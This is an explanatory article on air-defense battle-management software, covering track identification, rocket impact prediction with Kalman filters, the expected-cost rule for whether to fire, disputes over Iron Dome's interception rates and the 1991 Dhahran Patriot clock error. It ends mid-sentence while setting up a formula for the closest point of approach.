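# Automated threat evaluation and weapon assignment in air defense, and control by rules set in advance

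## What air-defense software does and where people can intervene

Air defense means finding hostile aircraft, missiles, rockets and drones and destroying them before they reach their targets. Most modern units do this with battle-management software, which uses radar data to keep a running list of what is in the air. The software has two main tasks. Threat evaluation is deciding which objects are hostile and ranking them by how dangerous they are to what the unit defends. Weapon-target assignment is deciding which interceptors (usually guided missiles), and how many, to fire at each threat. The software proposes these assignments, and in some modes it also launches the interceptors. Soldiers call whatever the unit defends, such as a town, base, ship or power station, a defended asset. Planners usually give each asset a numerical value so that the software can compare threats to different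 assets.

In 1940, people tracked and identified aircraft and assigned fighters to them. The controllers of Britain's Fighter Command read the air situation off a map table, where plotters moved counters as radar stations and ground observers telephoned in their reports. In the late 1950s, the American SAGE network moved much of the tracking into computers. According to Roux and van Vuuren's *Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support* (2007), programs that combined threat evaluation with weapon assignment became fairly common only around 2000, and most of them were aboard ships. A ship is an easier case than a land unit because it mainly has itself to protect, while a land unit may have a dozen assets that are far apart and of unequal importance. Ships' crews often let the system run fully automatically against incoming missiles. Roux and van Vuuren add that makers keep the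 inner workings of these programs secret, so the open literature describes a generic design better than it describes any fielded one.

### One rocket, from radar contact to result

Lt. Col. Levi Itach ran the Israeli army's early-warning branch during the 2014 Gaza war. In the Times of Israel's *Behind Israel's rocket warnings, an alarmingly complex system*, he gave the example of a Grad, an unguided artillery rocket, flying toward an Israeli town 40 km from the launcher.

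The process starts with sensors, which detect radar echoes and the heat of the rocket motor and send on a series of measured positions. Itach's soldiers received notice of a launch after five seconds. By then, the air force had ruled out that the object was a flock of birds or a crop-duster.

The software then merges reports from several sensors into a track, its running estimate of one object's position, speed and identity. Every later step uses the track, not the raw echoes, so a bad merge also leads to errors in the threat ranking and weapon assignment.

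The software next gives each track a label such as friend, unknown or hostile. It uses the track itself, the rules for who may fly where, and the result of an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio question that friendly aircraft answer with a coded reply. In the generic land system that Roux and van Vuuren describe, an operator called the air picture manager monitors this step and can change the label, the type of aircraft or the number of aircraft in a group. Usually only unknown and hostile tracks go on to the next step. A rocket carries no IFF transponder, but it can be identified by its path.

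The software then uses the track's position and speed to predict the area where the rocket will land. This area shrinks as the radars continue measuring. In Itach's example, the first estimate arrived soon after the launch notice, and five seconds later additional radars had narrowed it significantly. The software compares the area with the protected zones, the parts of the map where a predicted landing makes the rocket a target for interception. At this step, it excludes a rocket headed for an empty field.

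Threat evaluation ranks the surviving tracks by threat, using their predicted impacts and the list of defended assets. Aircraft are hard to rank because the threat depends on both what the pilot can do and what the pilot intends. Unguided rockets are easier because no one can steer them after launch, so the ranking can rely mostly on the landing point and the time to impact.

Weapon-target assignment uses the ranked list of threats, the position, readiness and remaining stock of each launcher, and the kill probability, which is the chance that one interceptor destroys the threat it is fired at. It then proposes pairings of launchers and threats. In Roux and van Vuuren's scheme, a second operator, the fire control operator, turns a proposal into an engagement order for a particular launcher crew, and can warn the crew beforehand so that it starts tracking the target early. The crew reports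 whether it will comply or cannot, and then reports tracking, firing and success.

In the last step, the software uses sensor data and crew reports to assess whether the rocket still exists. If it does, and enough time remains for another shot, the track goes back into the ranking. This loop runs at the same time for every other object in the sky.

### Layers, and four systems

Defenders usually use a layered defense, in which short-, medium- and long-range systems cover the same ground, so that a threat that gets past one comes within reach of the next. *Optimizing Threat Response in Integrated Air and Missile Defence* (Starý, Marek and Bilinová, 2026) uses generic ranges of 8 to 20 km for short-range missiles, 20 to 60 km for medium-range and 60 to 150 km for long-range ones, with guns for the last 1 to 5 km.

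If the outer layer of a defense has a kill probability of 0.8 and the inner one 0.7, only 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%, of threats should get past both. This expected remainder, counted in threats or in the value of what they would destroy, is called leakage. The multiplication holds only if the two layers fail independently and the defender uses both. A lower layer also can't always do the job of a higher one. Ynet's *Why Israel's defense shield failed over Dimona and Arad* describes a recent case. Israel's Arrow 3 intercepts ballistic missiles outside the atmosphere, while David's Sling, the middle layer, works lower down. Some of the Iranian missiles of 2026 carried warheads that released dozens of small bombs at an altitude of 7 to 8 km, and below that height the defense could hope to stop only a few of the bombs. The Israeli Air Force reported that it had intercepted 92% of about 440 missiles, which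 leaves roughly 35.

Four systems recur in the public record:

- Iron Dome is Israel's short-range layer, built against rockets like the Grad. Its first combat interception came on 7 April 2011, and the Jerusalem Post (2026) puts the total since then above 10,000.
- Patriot is the US Army's mobile system against aircraft and missiles.
- Aegis does a similar job aboard US Navy ships. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, note that both Aegis and Patriot can go as far as launching missiles without human input.
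- The Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), which the US Army selected in 2010, has no radar or missile of its own kind. It joins those of several makers under one control program and recommends which weapon to use, as Shephard Media's *Battle management C2 systems are driving the next phase* describes.

IBCS offers integrated fire control, a network in which one unit's radar data can guide another unit's interceptor. In an August 2025 test, data from a new Army radar still in development guided a Patriot interceptor to a simulated target, according to a company statement reported by Taylor (2025) in *Integrated Battle Command System tested by U.S. Army*. According to the maker's latest announcement, carried in Eurasia Review's *Northrop Grumman Selected To Build New Variant*, IBCS is in full-rate production, operational in Poland and fielded for US commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific.

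### How many seconds are left for a decision

The Grad from 40 km flies for two minutes. That sounds like plenty, and for a single rocket it nearly is. The time left for a decision is

$$t_{\text{decide}} = T - t_{\text{track}} - t_{\text{react}} - \frac{d}{v_i} - \frac{d}{v_r}$$

where $T$ is the flight time, $t_{\text{track}}$ the time spent on detection and early tracking, $t_{\text{react}}$ the launcher's reaction time, $d$ the distance from the town at which the interceptor meets the rocket, and $v_i$ and $v_r$ the speeds of interceptor and rocket. The last term is there because the meeting has to happen before the rocket arrives.

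Itach's account gives the flight time and the roughly ten seconds of early tracking. Forty kilometers in 120 seconds is an average of 333 meters per second over the ground. Starý and colleagues give generic short-range figures for the interceptor, with a speed of 700 to 900 meters per second and a reaction time of 3 to 6 seconds. The table is based on a speed of 800 meters per second, a reaction time of 6 seconds and a launcher next to the town. Its right-hand column starts from the shortest warning that DW's *How Israel's air defense system works* gives for people living near Gaza, which is 15 seconds from the siren.

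| | Grad from 40 km, met 8 km out | Town nearest Gaza, met 2 km out |
|---|---|---|
| Time at the start | 120 s | 15 s |
| Detection and early tracking | −10 s | already spent |
| Launcher reaction | −6 s | −6 s |
| Interceptor's flight | −10 s | −2.5 s |
| Rocket's flight beyond the meeting point | −24 s | −6 s |
| Left for a decision | 70 s | 0.5 s |

These rough estimates ignore height and treat both speeds as constant, and they are not Iron Dome's real figures. A launcher crew may also have the track a few seconds before the siren sounds, and a three-second reaction would raise the half second to three and a half seconds. Even so, a person has time to think about a single rocket fired from 40 km away, but hardly any time if it is fired from nearby.

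Operators have less time to judge each rocket when many arrive at once. If one operator must judge twenty Grad rockets in 70 seconds, that leaves 3.5 seconds for each. An attack with more simultaneous threats than the defense can handle is called a saturation attack, and it can exhaust the operators' attention as well as the supply of interceptors. An Iron Dome operator told Israel Today that when many rockets come in at once, the crew must choose "in a flash" which ones to shoot down, because an interceptor fired at a stray rocket won't be available later to protect a town.

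Waiting before acting also has a benefit, because longer tracking shrinks the predicted impact area. Itach's branch faced the same trade-off with its sirens. In his example, residents got 45 seconds of a 120-second flight to reach shelter, so the branch had used up to 75 seconds to work out whom to warn.

### Approving, halting and writing the rules

A person can intervene in this chain at three places. The most familiar is per-action approval, where someone must consent before each shot. The Iron Dome crew in Israel Today's account worked this way, with a soldier pressing the firing switch. Roux and van Vuuren report that South African doctrine also has the fire control operator send every engagement order by hand. The approver can consider the particular case, including things nobody foresaw, but must do so in the time available.

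In supervised automatic mode, the system fires by itself within set limits unless a person stops it. Not having to wait for approval helps against rockets fired from nearby, but the supervisor still has only a few seconds to notice a mistake and stop the launch.

Under policy-level control, people set the rules, the limits and the area of action before an attack and do not approve each action. Some of these rules are orders to people. Rules of engagement are a commander's orders on when and against whom a unit may use force. Weapon control status is a standing order (free, tight or hold) that sets how sure the unit must be before it fires. Other rules are part of the software. Engagement doctrine is the set of rules, entered before a fight, that determines which tracks the program may identify, recommend or fire on. People who write such rules have hours or weeks to think and can test them,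 but they cannot see the rocket the rules will apply to.

The same choice exists outside weapons, for users of AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions with software tools, such as editing files or sending messages. Its user can approve every action or set permission rules. Each rule allows a whole class of actions, refuses it, or refers it to a person, and software outside the model enforces the rules.

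A common scale of automation, which Roux and van Vuuren take from the engineer Mica Endsley, has five modes: the human does everything; the computer suggests options; the computer acts if the human consents; the computer acts unless the human vetoes; the computer acts alone. The third mode corresponds to per-action approval and the fourth to supervised automatic mode. Policy-level control is not a separate mode because the scale describes only the moment of action, and in every mode except the first the computer follows rules that people wrote beforehand.

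Real systems mix these forms. Patriot and Aegis crews can switch between modes ranging from manual identification to automatic fire that a human can halt. Itach's warning center had a programmed response for ordinary cases, but his soldiers could decide on the spot whether to sound the alarm when the predicted area barely touched the edge of a city. Ynet reports that in the 2026 war, Israel's air defense array chose which interceptor system to activate against each attack, under a policy the Air Force commander had set after considering stockpiles and available batteries.

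It is easy to overestimate how much control an operator has by approving every shot, because earlier rules have already shaped the list the operator works from. In the generic land system, settings determine which tracks reach threat evaluation at all, and Aegis crews can activate a doctrine that removes tracks from the display when they match the criteria for clutter. The operator may also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Kahn and colleagues find this bias in the Patriot friendly-fire incidents of 2003. In some of those incidents, the system was in its semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement of a misidentified track.

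## Predicting where a rocket will land and whether to fire

After an unguided rocket's motor burns out, only gravity and the air act on it, so a computer with radar measurements of the early flight can calculate the rest of its path. The prediction always has some error, and the defender often has to decide whether to fire at the rocket while that error is still large.

### From radar measurements to a point on the map

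A radar measures a rocket's distance, its compass direction and its angle above the horizon. *Enhanced Ballistic Trajectory Estimation from Radar Data Using the Cubature Kalman Filter* (Crus, da Silva and Apolinário, 2025) simulates a radar that takes ten measurements a second, with standard errors of 10 m in distance and 2 milliradians in each angle. For a rocket 14 km away, an error of 2 milliradians, about a tenth of a degree, shifts the measured position sideways by 28 m.

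To get from a string of slightly wrong positions to a landing point, the software needs a motion model, an equation for how the rocket's velocity changes from one moment to the next. Crus and colleagues treat the rocket as a single point:

$$\frac{d\vec V}{dt} = -\frac{\rho\, S\, C_d}{2m}\,\|\vec V\|\,\vec V + \vec g$$

The last term is gravity, and the one before it is drag, which acts against the direction of flight and grows roughly with the square of the speed. The drag term also depends on the air density $\rho$, which falls with height, and on the rocket's cross-section $S$, mass $m$ and drag coefficient $C_d$. The coefficient reflects the rocket's shape and changes sharply around the speed of sound. While the motor burns, the model also needs a term for thrust.

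The usual way to combine such a model with measurements is a Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. It repeats two steps. First it uses the motion model to move the old estimate forward to the time of the next measurement, and increases the uncertainty a little because the model is imperfect. Then it shifts the predicted position part of the way toward the new measurement:

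$$\text{new estimate} = \text{prediction} + K \times (\text{measurement} - \text{prediction}), \qquad K = \frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_m^2}$$

Here $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_m$ are the standard errors of the prediction and the measurement. If they are 100 m and 50 m, $K$ is 0.8, so the new estimate lies four fifths of the way from the prediction to the measurement. Its standard error is 45 m, smaller than either of the other two. A real filter uses matrices to do the same calculation for position and speed in three dimensions at once.

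To find the impact point, the software runs the motion model forward from the latest estimate until the path meets the ground. It carries the uncertainty forward too, which gives an ellipse on the map around the predicted point. Bar-Shalom, Willett and colleagues (2012), in *Impact Point Prediction for Thrusting Projectiles in the Presence of Wind*, size the ellipse so that it should contain the true impact point 99% of the time, and suggest it as a "warning zone". They then simulated mortar rounds with rocket motors to see how quickly the error falls. Their 120 mm round flew about 7 km in 41 seconds, and with a fairly good radar and no wind the results were:

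| Share of the flight observed | Time since launch | Typical error of the predicted impact point |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6 s | 748 m |
| 20% | 8 s | 523 m |
| 30% | 12 s | 309 m |
| 40% | 16 s | 131 m |
| 50% | 20 s | 49 m |

Fourteen seconds of extra tracking cut the error by a factor of fifteen, but also used up 14 of the 35 seconds that remained.

The early errors are so large partly because thrust and drag act along the same line. With only a second or two of data, a filter can't easily distinguish a strong motor with high drag from a weaker motor with low drag. Bar-Shalom and colleagues therefore ran four filters in parallel, each with a different initial guess about drag, and kept the one whose predictions best matched the radar data. Even then, more of the predictions fell outside the 99% ellipse when the filter had data from only a short stretch of flight. The early ellipse, although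 large, therefore still understates the error when a defender against short-range rockets may have to act.

When the simulated filter had no wind data, a crosswind pushed its predictions to one side and a tailwind made them fall short. The filter could correct for the wind almost completely if given its speed and direction.

The choice of algorithm can matter as much as the radar. Crus and colleagues fed the same simulated measurements of a 70 mm rocket to three versions of the Kalman filter. With the oldest, the extended Kalman filter, half of the predicted impacts fell within 448 m of the true point. With the newest, the cubature filter, half fell within 66 m, but the computation took 244 milliseconds instead of 73. All three filters were given the rocket's drag beforehand. A real defender has to infer it, for instance by identifying the type of rocket from the first measurements and looking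 up its drag in a database.

### A worked example

Without air, and on flat ground, a rocket that starts at speed $v$ and angle $\theta$ lands at a distance

$$R = \frac{v^2 \sin 2\theta}{g}$$

At 600 m/s and 40 degrees, that is about 36 km. Drag would bring a real rocket down well short of this, but the formula shows how small errors in the estimate become large ones on the ground:

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial v} = \frac{2R}{v} \approx 120 \text{ m per m/s}, \qquad \frac{\partial R}{\partial \theta} = \frac{2v^2\cos 2\theta}{g} \approx 220 \text{ m per degree}$$

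An error of 1 m/s in speed, one part in 600, moves the impact by 120 m. An error of one degree in launch angle moves it by only 220 m, because the launch angle of 40 degrees is close to 45, where range is greatest and hardly changes with angle. For a launch at 20 degrees, the same error would move the impact by almost a kilometer. For the 40-degree launch, an error of one degree in compass heading moves the impact about 630 m sideways.

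Suppose the filter estimates the speed with a standard error of 1.5 m/s and the angle with a standard error of 0.4 degrees. These errors contribute about 180 m and 90 m to the error in the predicted landing point. If they are independent, they combine to $\sqrt{180^2 + 90^2}$, or about 200 m.

If the straight edge of a protected zone is 400 m beyond the predicted impact point, the rocket lands inside only by flying at least two standard errors too far. For normally distributed errors, the chance of that is 2.3%. Earlier in the flight, when the standard error might be 400 m, the same predicted point would have given a chance of 16%. Later, with a standard error of 100 m, the chance would be about 0.003%. Two officers seeing the same predicted point ten seconds apart could therefore have good reasons for opposite decisions. The 2.3% also assumes that the normal curve is accurate far from its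 center, and the outliers in Bar-Shalom and colleagues' simulations give reason to suspect that the true chance is higher.

### The fire-or-ignore rule

Let $p$ be the chance that the rocket lands in a protected zone, $H$ the harm it would do there, $k$ the kill probability and $c$ the worth of one interceptor. If the defender holds fire, the expected loss is $pH$. If the defender fires once, it is $pH(1-k) + c$. Firing is better when

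$$p \times H \times k > c \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{c}{Hk}$$

If the harm is \$5 million, the kill probability is 0.9 and an interceptor is worth \$100,000 (all made-up figures), the threshold is 2.2%. The rocket in the example, at 2.3%, is just above it, so the battery fires. If interceptors are running short and the commander values each at \$300,000, the threshold rises to 6.7% and the battery doesn't fire. If the zone contains a hospital and the harm is \$50 million, the threshold falls to 0.2% with interceptors valued at \$100,000.

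Each of the four numbers looks technical, but each also contains a choice about values.

| Number | Who sets it | The judgment in it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of landing in a zone, $p$ | Engineers, through the motion model and its assumed errors; planners, who draw the zones | Which places count as protected, and how wide a safety margin they get |
| Harm, $H$ | Commanders and civil authorities | How to weigh deaths, injuries, a power station and public fear on one scale |
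| Kill probability, $k$ | The maker and the military, from tests and combat | Whether a "kill" means a destroyed warhead or only a rocket knocked off course |
| Worth of an interceptor, $c$ | Commanders and the government | How much the people under today's rocket count against the people under next week's |

Money is a convenient scale here, but any other would work, provided that someone assigns both harm and interceptors a value on it.

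A system can also use a simpler rule that considers only whether a rocket is predicted to land in a protected zone. This is equivalent to giving every place inside a zone the same high value and every place outside a value of zero. If a planner leaves a family's farmhouse 50 m outside the zone, the system will not fire at a rocket heading for it, however certain the prediction is.

### Iron Dome's software

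Public descriptions of Iron Dome are closer to the simpler rule. According to Defense Update's *Iron Dome Battle management Demonstrated*, the software plots each rocket's path continuously, marks in red any that threatens a protected area, and then searches for ways to intercept it. Within a few seconds it works through more than 800 solutions per target, each a different combination of target, interceptor, launcher and launch unit. It looks for an interception outside the protected areas that also respects no-fire zones, keeps friendly aircraft safe and limits damage on the ground. It then suggests one and asks the operator for permission to launch. The operator's map also shows "safe impact areas", so the setup includes places where a rocket may fall as well as the areas to protect.

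Once launched, the interceptor, called Tamir, flies to the planned meeting point, finds the rocket with its own sensor and explodes close to it.

Defense Update's account reads like the maker's presentation. Joanna van der Merwe, writing for the think tank CEPA after the fighting of May 2021, rated the system highly effective but focused more on its limits. The software works within parameters that people programmed beforehand, such as how to recognize a rocket and how to tell whether it threatens something valuable. Rockets outside those parameters get through, for example when their flight is too short for interception. Some rockets in a large enough barrage may also get through. The Israeli military updates the software as it learns, but van der Merwe argues that the updates come too slowly at the height of a fight. Her account is consistent with the earlier table, which shows half a second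 left for a decision near Gaza. Software updates cannot remove that limit because it comes from the distance.

### What the interception figures count

Israeli officials and Iron Dome's maker, Rafael, usually report a success rate above 90%. What that means depends on which rockets are in the denominator. In the 2014 Gaza war, the Israeli military counted 3,356 rockets fired by 4 August. Of these, 475 failed or came down in Gaza, 578 were interceptions, 116 hit populated areas and 2,187 landed elsewhere. That allows two rates, and reports on the whole war supplied another:

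- 20% of the rockets that reached Israel (578 of 2,881)
- 83% of those that either hit a populated area or met an interceptor (578 of 694)
- 92% of the rockets and mortar shells that the batteries engaged (735 of 799)

All of these figures are correct. The 20% mostly reflects rockets that the software deliberately ignored, and the 92% excludes any dangerous rockets that no one fired at.

The 83% has a less obvious weakness, because the count of threats comes partly from the system's own predictions. If 100 rockets are headed for houses and Iron Dome stops 85, the rate is 85%. Suppose a planner then widens the zones, and the batteries also engage 60 rockets that would have landed in fields, stopping 51. The nine they miss land in fields and aren't counted as hits. The count of threats is now 151, made up of 136 interceptions and the 15 rockets that hit houses. The rate rises to 90%, although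 the system protects no more houses than before.

The National Interest's *Israel Just Put Doubts About the Iron Dome to Rest* breaks down the rockets that Palestinian Islamic Jihad fired at Israel from Gaza in May 2023. About 17% misfired or landed in Gaza. About 40% of the rockets that reached Israel threatened populated areas, and Israel claimed to have intercepted 97% of those. Together, these figures imply that about 1% of the rockets fired hit a populated area. The article treats these results as settling the old doubts about Iron Dome, but the 97% is Israel's own figure.

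Five months later, Hamas attacked with far more rockets at once. *Israel faced 'unprecedented, sustained' bombardment during Iran war, official says* (Abushamala, 2026) relays an Israeli television report on the army's own investigation. The investigation found that nearly half of about 3,700 rockets fired in the first four hours of 7 October 2023 were not intercepted and that the batteries ran out of interceptors within hours. The first figure does not by itself show failure, since in earlier rounds more than half of the rockets were headed for open ground and needed no interceptor. The empty launchers are clearer evidence of failure, which the investigation described as serious. The prediction software may have worked perfectly that morning, but batteries without interceptors could not carry out a decision to fire.

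The claims have since become larger. In May 2026 Rafael's chairman, Yuval Steinitz, said that Iron Dome had a success rate close to 99% against 40,000 rockets from Gaza and Lebanon, as JNS's *Steinitz* (2026) reports. Taken literally, that means more than 39,000 interceptions, but the Jerusalem Post that year put the total since the system entered service at more than 10,000. If that total is roughly right, most of the 40,000 must be rockets that the software ignored, and the 99% must refer to a much smaller group that Steinitz did not specify. In June 2026 Israel's defense ministry announced that it had finished a broad series of Iron Dome tests using lessons from the recent fighting. According to Abushamala, the ministry also credited the system with thousands of interceptions during the war, while Israeli and foreign media reported repeated failures against missiles and drones.

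News reports add to the confusion by using "Iron Dome" for all of Israel's air defenses. The Zambian Observer's *Israel’s Iron Dome Triumph* uses the name in its headline for the 92% rate against Iranian missiles, which covers all of Israel's layers and allied support. Iran International's *Israel defense firm says Iron Dome intercepted most Iran missiles* also uses it in the headline, for Steinitz's statement that only several dozen of about 1,500 Iranian missiles got through. There is at least an outside estimate for ballistic missiles. Fetter and Wright (2025) used press stories, published reports and videos of Iran's 2024 attacks to estimate how many missiles arrived and how many warheads got past the defenses. They concluded that Israel stopped 80 to 85% of the missiles it engaged in April 2024, which is good but well short of 99%.

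### The critics and the videos

Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2014 that Iron Dome hardly worked at all. He studied videos of the smoke trails that interceptors leave. On his analysis, a Tamir has a real chance of destroying the warhead only if it meets the rocket almost head-on, and most of the trails showed it approaching from the side or from behind. Defense One's *This Scientist Explains Why Israel's Iron Dome Is Overrated* (2014) reproduces his arithmetic. Fewer than 20% of the engagements were head-on, the kill probability in those was 0.3 to 0.6, and in all others it was roughly zero:

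$$0.2 \times (0.3 \text{ to } 0.6) = 0.06 \text{ to } 0.12$$

Because 20% was an upper limit and the videos did not show how closely the interceptors passed, he lowered his overall estimate to 5% or less. Another critic, Richard Lloyd, also worked from pictures of interceptions and estimated 30 to 40%. The gap between the two estimates gives an idea of how much they depend on assumptions about the warhead.

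Bellingcat's *Don't Doubt the Iron Dome* (2016) replied to Postol on several points. Postol expected a successful interception to show two explosions, first the Tamir's warhead and then the rocket's. The two are only a few thousandths of a second apart, and an ordinary video camera takes a frame about every 33 thousandths, so it would usually not show them separately. A smoke trail filmed from one side can also mislead the viewer about the angle of approach. And Postol modeled the Tamir's warhead on a smaller version of the Patriot's, but a patent shows that Rafael knew by 2006 that simply scaling down would not work. These replies seriously weaken the 5% figure, but they do not establish 90%, because the videos are too poor to prove either misses or kills.

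Low casualties don't settle the matter either. Postol credited them to Israel's sirens and shelters, which would save lives even if every interceptor missed. Property damage is a better test because sirens and shelters don't protect buildings. In the winter of 2008–09, before Iron Dome existed, Israelis filed about 1,900 damage claims for roughly 800 rockets and mortar shells that landed in Israel, or 2.4 for each. In 2012, with the first batteries in place and a claimed interception rate of about 85%, there were 2.9 claims per arriving rocket. In 2014, there were about 4,600 claims for some 4,700 rockets and shells, or 1.0 for each.

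The comparison is rough, since the rockets differed in size and aim, and short-range mortar shells made up more of the fire in 2014. It still suggests that Iron Dome's success rate was much higher than 5% by 2014, but gives little support to the official figure for 2012.

### Where prediction breaks

Everything so far assumes that the object is unsteered and stays in one piece. A small amount of steering is enough to spoil the forecast. A sideways acceleration $a$ that lasts for a time $t$ moves the impact point by $\tfrac{1}{2}at^2$, so a twentieth of the acceleration of gravity over 40 seconds moves it by about 400 m, the whole distance to the edge of the zone in the example above. *Impact Time and Point Predicted Using a Neural Extended Kalman Filter* describes one remedy, which is to add a neural network to the ballistic motion model and adjust it during the flight to fit the target's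 maneuvers. This can improve the tracking of a turn that has already begun, but it cannot predict where the missile will turn next. Drones and cruise missiles fly under power all the way, so there is no free fall to extrapolate, and the defender has to judge where they are going by other means.

A missile that breaks up in flight poses a different problem, because one track becomes several and each piece has its own mass, shape and drag. Light pieces slow down quickly and fall short, while a compact warhead flies farther. The filter has to start over on each piece with little time left, and at first it is unclear which one carries the explosive.

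Even an accurate prediction can mislead when a missile carries a cluster warhead, as some Iranian missiles did in 2026. The ellipse shows where the missile would have landed if it had stayed whole, but the small bombs it releases land over a much wider area. A missile aimed just outside a zone may therefore still scatter bombs inside it. A planner can allow for this by widening the zone, but the system will then fire at more ordinary missiles that would have hit nothing.

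The defense also produces falling objects of its own. Even a successful interception drops metal, and if the Tamir breaks the rocket's casing but leaves the warhead intact, the warhead comes down too. In a passage that Scholars and Rogues' *The contrails have it* (2014) quotes, Postol warns that debris can seriously injure people who are not in shelters. The firing rule should therefore include the expected harm from debris, $D$:

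$$p \times H \times k > c + D$$

This is one reason for Iron Dome's software to look for meeting points outside the protected areas. If a rocket is probably headed for a field, $D$ can outweigh the whole left-hand side, and then firing makes people less safe even if interceptors cost nothing.

### The clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit an American barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, killing 28 soldiers and wounding 97 people. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* reports that no Patriots were fired as it came down. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, traces the failure to how the system's computer handled time.

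After first detecting a possible Scud, the Patriot computer calculated where in the sky the missile should appear next. GAO calls this region the range gate. The computer processed only the echoes from inside it, and an object found there counted as a confirmed Scud. The calculation used the missile's speed and the time of the last detection. The system's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the computer converted the count into seconds with 24-bit arithmetic. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, so every tick lost about a ten-millionth of a second. GAO shows how the loss built up:

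| Hours since the last restart | Clock error | Shift of the range gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 s | 7 m |
| 8 | 0.0275 s | 55 m |
| 20 | 0.0687 s | 137 m |
| 100 | 0.3433 s | 687 m |

After about 20 hours of operation, the gate had moved so far that the target lay outside it. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, so its radar searched the wrong part of the sky and the computer never confirmed the Scud.

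A Kalman filter relies on measurement errors being random and centered on the true value, so that they average out as data arrive. Unlike the errors in the earlier examples, a clock that drifts in one direction produces a bias that more measurements don't remove and the calculated uncertainty doesn't include. A person couldn't have prevented the failure by approving or refusing the shot, because the system offers no shot to approve without a confirmed track.

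The Army had enough information to act two weeks before the attack. On 11 February, its Patriot office received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. Israeli crews had collected the data by attaching recorders to their Patriots, which American commanders had declined to do for fear that the recorders would shut the system down. The designers had expected a mobile unit that would run for only a few hours at each site, and Army officials assumed that American crews restarted their systems often. They released corrected software on 16 February, but arranging wartime transport took days, and the software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

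Meanwhile, on 21 February, the office had warned Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the gate. It did not say how long, although the Israeli data were enough to work out the limit of about 20 hours. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero, so an order to restart every eight hours would have kept the shift at 55 m or less.

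## Identifying tracks and ranking threats

When an object can steer, the defender can't rely on a predicted impact point and has to judge both whether the object is hostile and how much harm it could do to the defended assets. A hostile object may pose little danger, as with an enemy reconnaissance plane on its way home. A friendly bomber crossing an air base could destroy the base, but its crew doesn't intend to.

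In their review, Roux and van Vuuren recommend that designers finish identification before threat evaluation begins. The later steps can then treat every track they receive as a threat that the operator has permission to engage. A technical note by DSTO, then Australia's defense research organization, likewise uses separate networks for identification and threat evaluation. Separating the steps keeps each one simple, but it makes identification errors hard to catch because the ranking software uses the label without checking it.

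### The evidence for identification

Liebhaber and Feher, in *Air Threat Assessment*, reviewed a series of studies of how US Navy personnel judge aircraft. Their research produced a list of 16 cues, which runs from speed and height to whether the aircraft is over land or sea and whether it carries weapons under its wings. Most cues have a harmless explanation as well as a threatening one:

| Evidence | What suggests an enemy | A harmless explanation |
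|---|---|---|
| IFF | No valid reply | A broken transponder or an old code |
| Speed | As fast as an attacking jet or a missile | A friendly pilot escaping enemy fire |
| Height | Very low, where radar coverage is poor | A helicopter, or a jet about to land |
| Course | Straight toward a defended asset | The asset is an air base and the pilot lives there |
| Flight corridor | Outside the permitted lanes | A storm, damage or an outdated map |
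| Radio emissions | Jamming, or a radar type the enemy uses | A friendly jammer, or an aircraft type that both sides fly |

In 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British jet that its software had classified as a missile. An attacker can also build decoys to fit a classification profile.

Flight corridors are useful because the defender makes the rules. Roux and van Vuuren (2008), in *Real-time threat evaluation in a ground based air defence environment*, list the violations: entering a prohibited zone without authorization, entering a restricted zone anywhere but at its gates, leaving a safety lane, and flying at a forbidden speed, height or direction. Violations help to tell friend from enemy only if friendly pilots have the current rules and can follow them.

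The radar echo can also reveal the type of aircraft. The spinning parts of a jet engine, for example, leave a pattern in the echo that differs between engines. But these techniques usually work only at short range, and the radar has to stay pointed at one target for a long time.

### Why a missing IFF reply proves little

An aircraft that sends a correct coded reply is very likely friendly, since an enemy would need the right equipment and the current code. If the defender receives no valid reply, the aircraft may be an enemy, a civilian aircraft without military equipment, or a friendly aircraft whose pilot loaded yesterday's code or whose wing blocked the antenna during a turn. Jamming can also drown out a reply, and the defender's own IFF equipment can be faulty, as it was aboard the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which shot down an American fighter in 2024.

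How much silence means depends on who else is flying. Suppose 1,000 aircraft cross a sector and 50 of them are hostile. None of the hostile ones gives a valid reply, and neither do 4% of the others (all made-up figures). The chance that a silent aircraft is hostile is then

$$\frac{50}{50 + 0.04 \times 950} = \frac{50}{88} \approx 57\%$$

If only 10 of the 1,000 were hostile, the chance would be 20%, so a commander who treated every silent aircraft as an enemy would be wrong 80% of the time.

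More evidence helps, but it is easy to count it twice. Suppose 90% of hostile aircraft fly outside the corridors and only 10% of the others do. Of the 88 silent aircraft, about 45 hostile ones and 4 others would be outside, which raises the chance that such an aircraft is hostile to 92%. This assumes that silence and a wrong course have unrelated causes, but battle damage can cause both. If half of the silent friendly aircraft are also off course, the chance is 70%, so three in ten aircraft that are both silent and off course are friendly. Software that treats the two clues as independent will be overconfident that damaged aircraft returning home are hostile.

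Under Roux and van Vuuren's example rules, an aircraft that responds wrongly to an IFF query can be labeled "unknown" or "hostile". Aircraft with either label go on the ranked list, so any difference in when they may be fired on has to come from the engagement rules.

### Flags, scores, fuzzy rules and networks

The simplest method of threat evaluation flags a track when its behavior crosses a threshold. In the design by Roux and van Vuuren, some flags are absolute, such as a breach of the airspace rules or the use of jamming. Others compare an aircraft's current behavior with its past behavior. If its speed has averaged 200 m/s with a standard deviation of 5 m/s, a threshold of three standard deviations flags it above 215 or below 185 m/s. Flags require little knowledge of the enemy, and operators can turn off the ones they don't want. However, flags don't rank aircraft, so an operator with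 five flagged aircraft can't tell from the flags which to deal with first. Flags based on past speed also work worst on a pilot who changes speed constantly, because the normal range becomes so wide.

Scores make ranking possible. A common one uses the closest point of approach, the point on the aircraft's present straight course where it would be nearest to the asset. If $\vec r$ is the aircraft's position relative to the asset and $\vec v$ its velocity, then the time to that point and the distance by which the aircraft will miss the asset are

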